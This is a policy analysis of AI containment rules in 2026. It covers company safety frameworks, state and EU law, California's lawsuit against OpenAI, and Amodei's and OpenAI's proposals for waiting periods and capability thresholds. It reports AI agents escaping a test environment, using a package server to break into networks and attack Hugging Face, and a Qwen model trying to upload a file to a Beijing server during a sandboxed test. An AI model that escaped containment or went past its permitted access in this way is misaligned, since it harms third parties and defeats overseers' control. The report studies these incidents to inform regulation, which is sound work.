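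Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw less to lose than other critics did. They concluded that admitting the constraint was better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't honor. They also valued the new reports, which cover some models used only inside the company as well.

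Critics still have substantial objections. A public pause would have drawn far more attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Anthropic also still largely assesses itself, and it could have made unconditional promises that required little of it, such as minimum staffing for safety work. Critics also argue that if no company can realistically wait alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that make everyone wait.

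### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 doesn't require complete containment before a dangerous capability exists. It holds a large developer to its own published framework, but sets no deadline for a particular barrier to work beyond any in that framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

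SB 53 covers models before release. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore does much more to deter a developer from quietly breaking a commitment than to stop it from replacing that commitment with a weaker one.

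New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach and also leave the timing of most safeguards to the developer.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring containment first. A company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to report to the regulator before putting the model on the market. But the company largely defines what counts as acceptable. The underlying AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so it may not cover a prototype kept inside an American laboratory.

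Some bills pending in Congress address competition from China. Amodei supports three of them, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They would tighten controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This could slow Chinese developers and give American companies more time to build barriers, but the bills wouldn't require the companies to build them.

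### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test such models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026).

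The state relies on two general areas of law, claiming that the testing was a public nuisance, roughly a danger imposed on the community, and that OpenAI broke the state's ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already got out. According to City & State PA (2026), attorneys general from several states had made a similar argument in an August letter that cited consumer protection and privacy laws.

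California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering a subpoena with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

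In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. That is partly true, since Anthropic's tests also led to break-ins, but it doesn't answer the claim about foreseeability. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the package server as a route into the network and let the test continue.

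A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it can't replace a rule about what must be ready beforehand. But a win for California would give developers a strong financial reason to secure a test environment before putting a dangerous model in it. Such a ruling would also apply to a company whose rivals were less careful, which a voluntary pause cannot achieve.

### Two proposals on 30 November

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from 30 November, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. It instead outlines a possible law that would require every leading developer to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally,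 submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps on evaluators across the industry.

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but could use it for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

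The agency could also block training or deployment of a model above certain capability levels if safety and security hadn't improved to match. This part of the proposal comes closest to requiring containment first. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the essay gives no values for those levels. Nobody can therefore tell yet which barriers a developer would need or when.

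Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. That shows a leading developer can wait for a while on its own, even if it has not committed to waiting.

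In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such waits would gain, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months |

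These medians come from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the waits are short compared with the time some safeguards take. Two extra months is little more than a quarter of the time Anthropic needed for its method of finding jailbreaks.

Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if repeated for each of six more generations of models, they would total only 84 days. Lifland is less critical of the idea but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants American developers to pause research now while the government seeks an international agreement, and to resume as slowly as competition allows if China refuses.

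A waiting period also doesn't remove the need to contain a model during testing, which is one of the main containment problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A developer has to test a model during the wait to learn what it can do, so the sandbox has to be ready on the first day.

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. Passing the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

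The plan builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure, but by itself it is a poor guide to hacking ability. Later training can teach a model to attack software without making it much better at predicting text, so the other tests would have to detect that skill.

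OpenAI wants shared thresholds for the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. It had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September for safety work, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind for being cautious. In a post quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The missing details include who would judge the evidence and what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

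### Regulators, rivals and downloaded models

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the regulators. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut others out, which economists call regulatory capture.

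The proposals partly guard against the second danger by exempting small companies. A framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The first danger is harder to remove, because an agency would depend on the leading companies for much of its expertise, and its decisions could delay one company's model while a rival's was on sale.

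Outsiders cannot easily verify what companies do when they regulate themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the delay ends. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Independent evaluators could check both the delay and the exemptions, but Mowshowitz doubts that they have received the full access the companies promised. Even an honest delay binds only the company that makes it, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

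Open-weight models limit what any American rule can achieve. A law could stop an American company from publishing weights, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded or bind a developer in China. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. If a rule slowed American companies by two months and the makers of open-weight models kept their pace, that gap would shrink to between two and five months. It might shrink less, since those developers learn from the leading models and could slow down too.

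Anyone who downloads such a model has to supply their own sandbox. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, saw Alibaba's Qwen3.8 try to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Without a sandbox, nothing would stop an upload like this, and the user might never notice it.

The spread of open weights gives defenders good reason to prepare quickly, but it is a weak reason for a frontier developer to skip containment. The strongest new abilities still tend to appear first inside a few companies, where an escape can do harm months before anyone outside has a comparable model. A rule covering those companies would protect people during that period. The hardest barriers may take years to build, and a rule meant to cover those years would also need China's agreement. So far, the US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI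 incidents.
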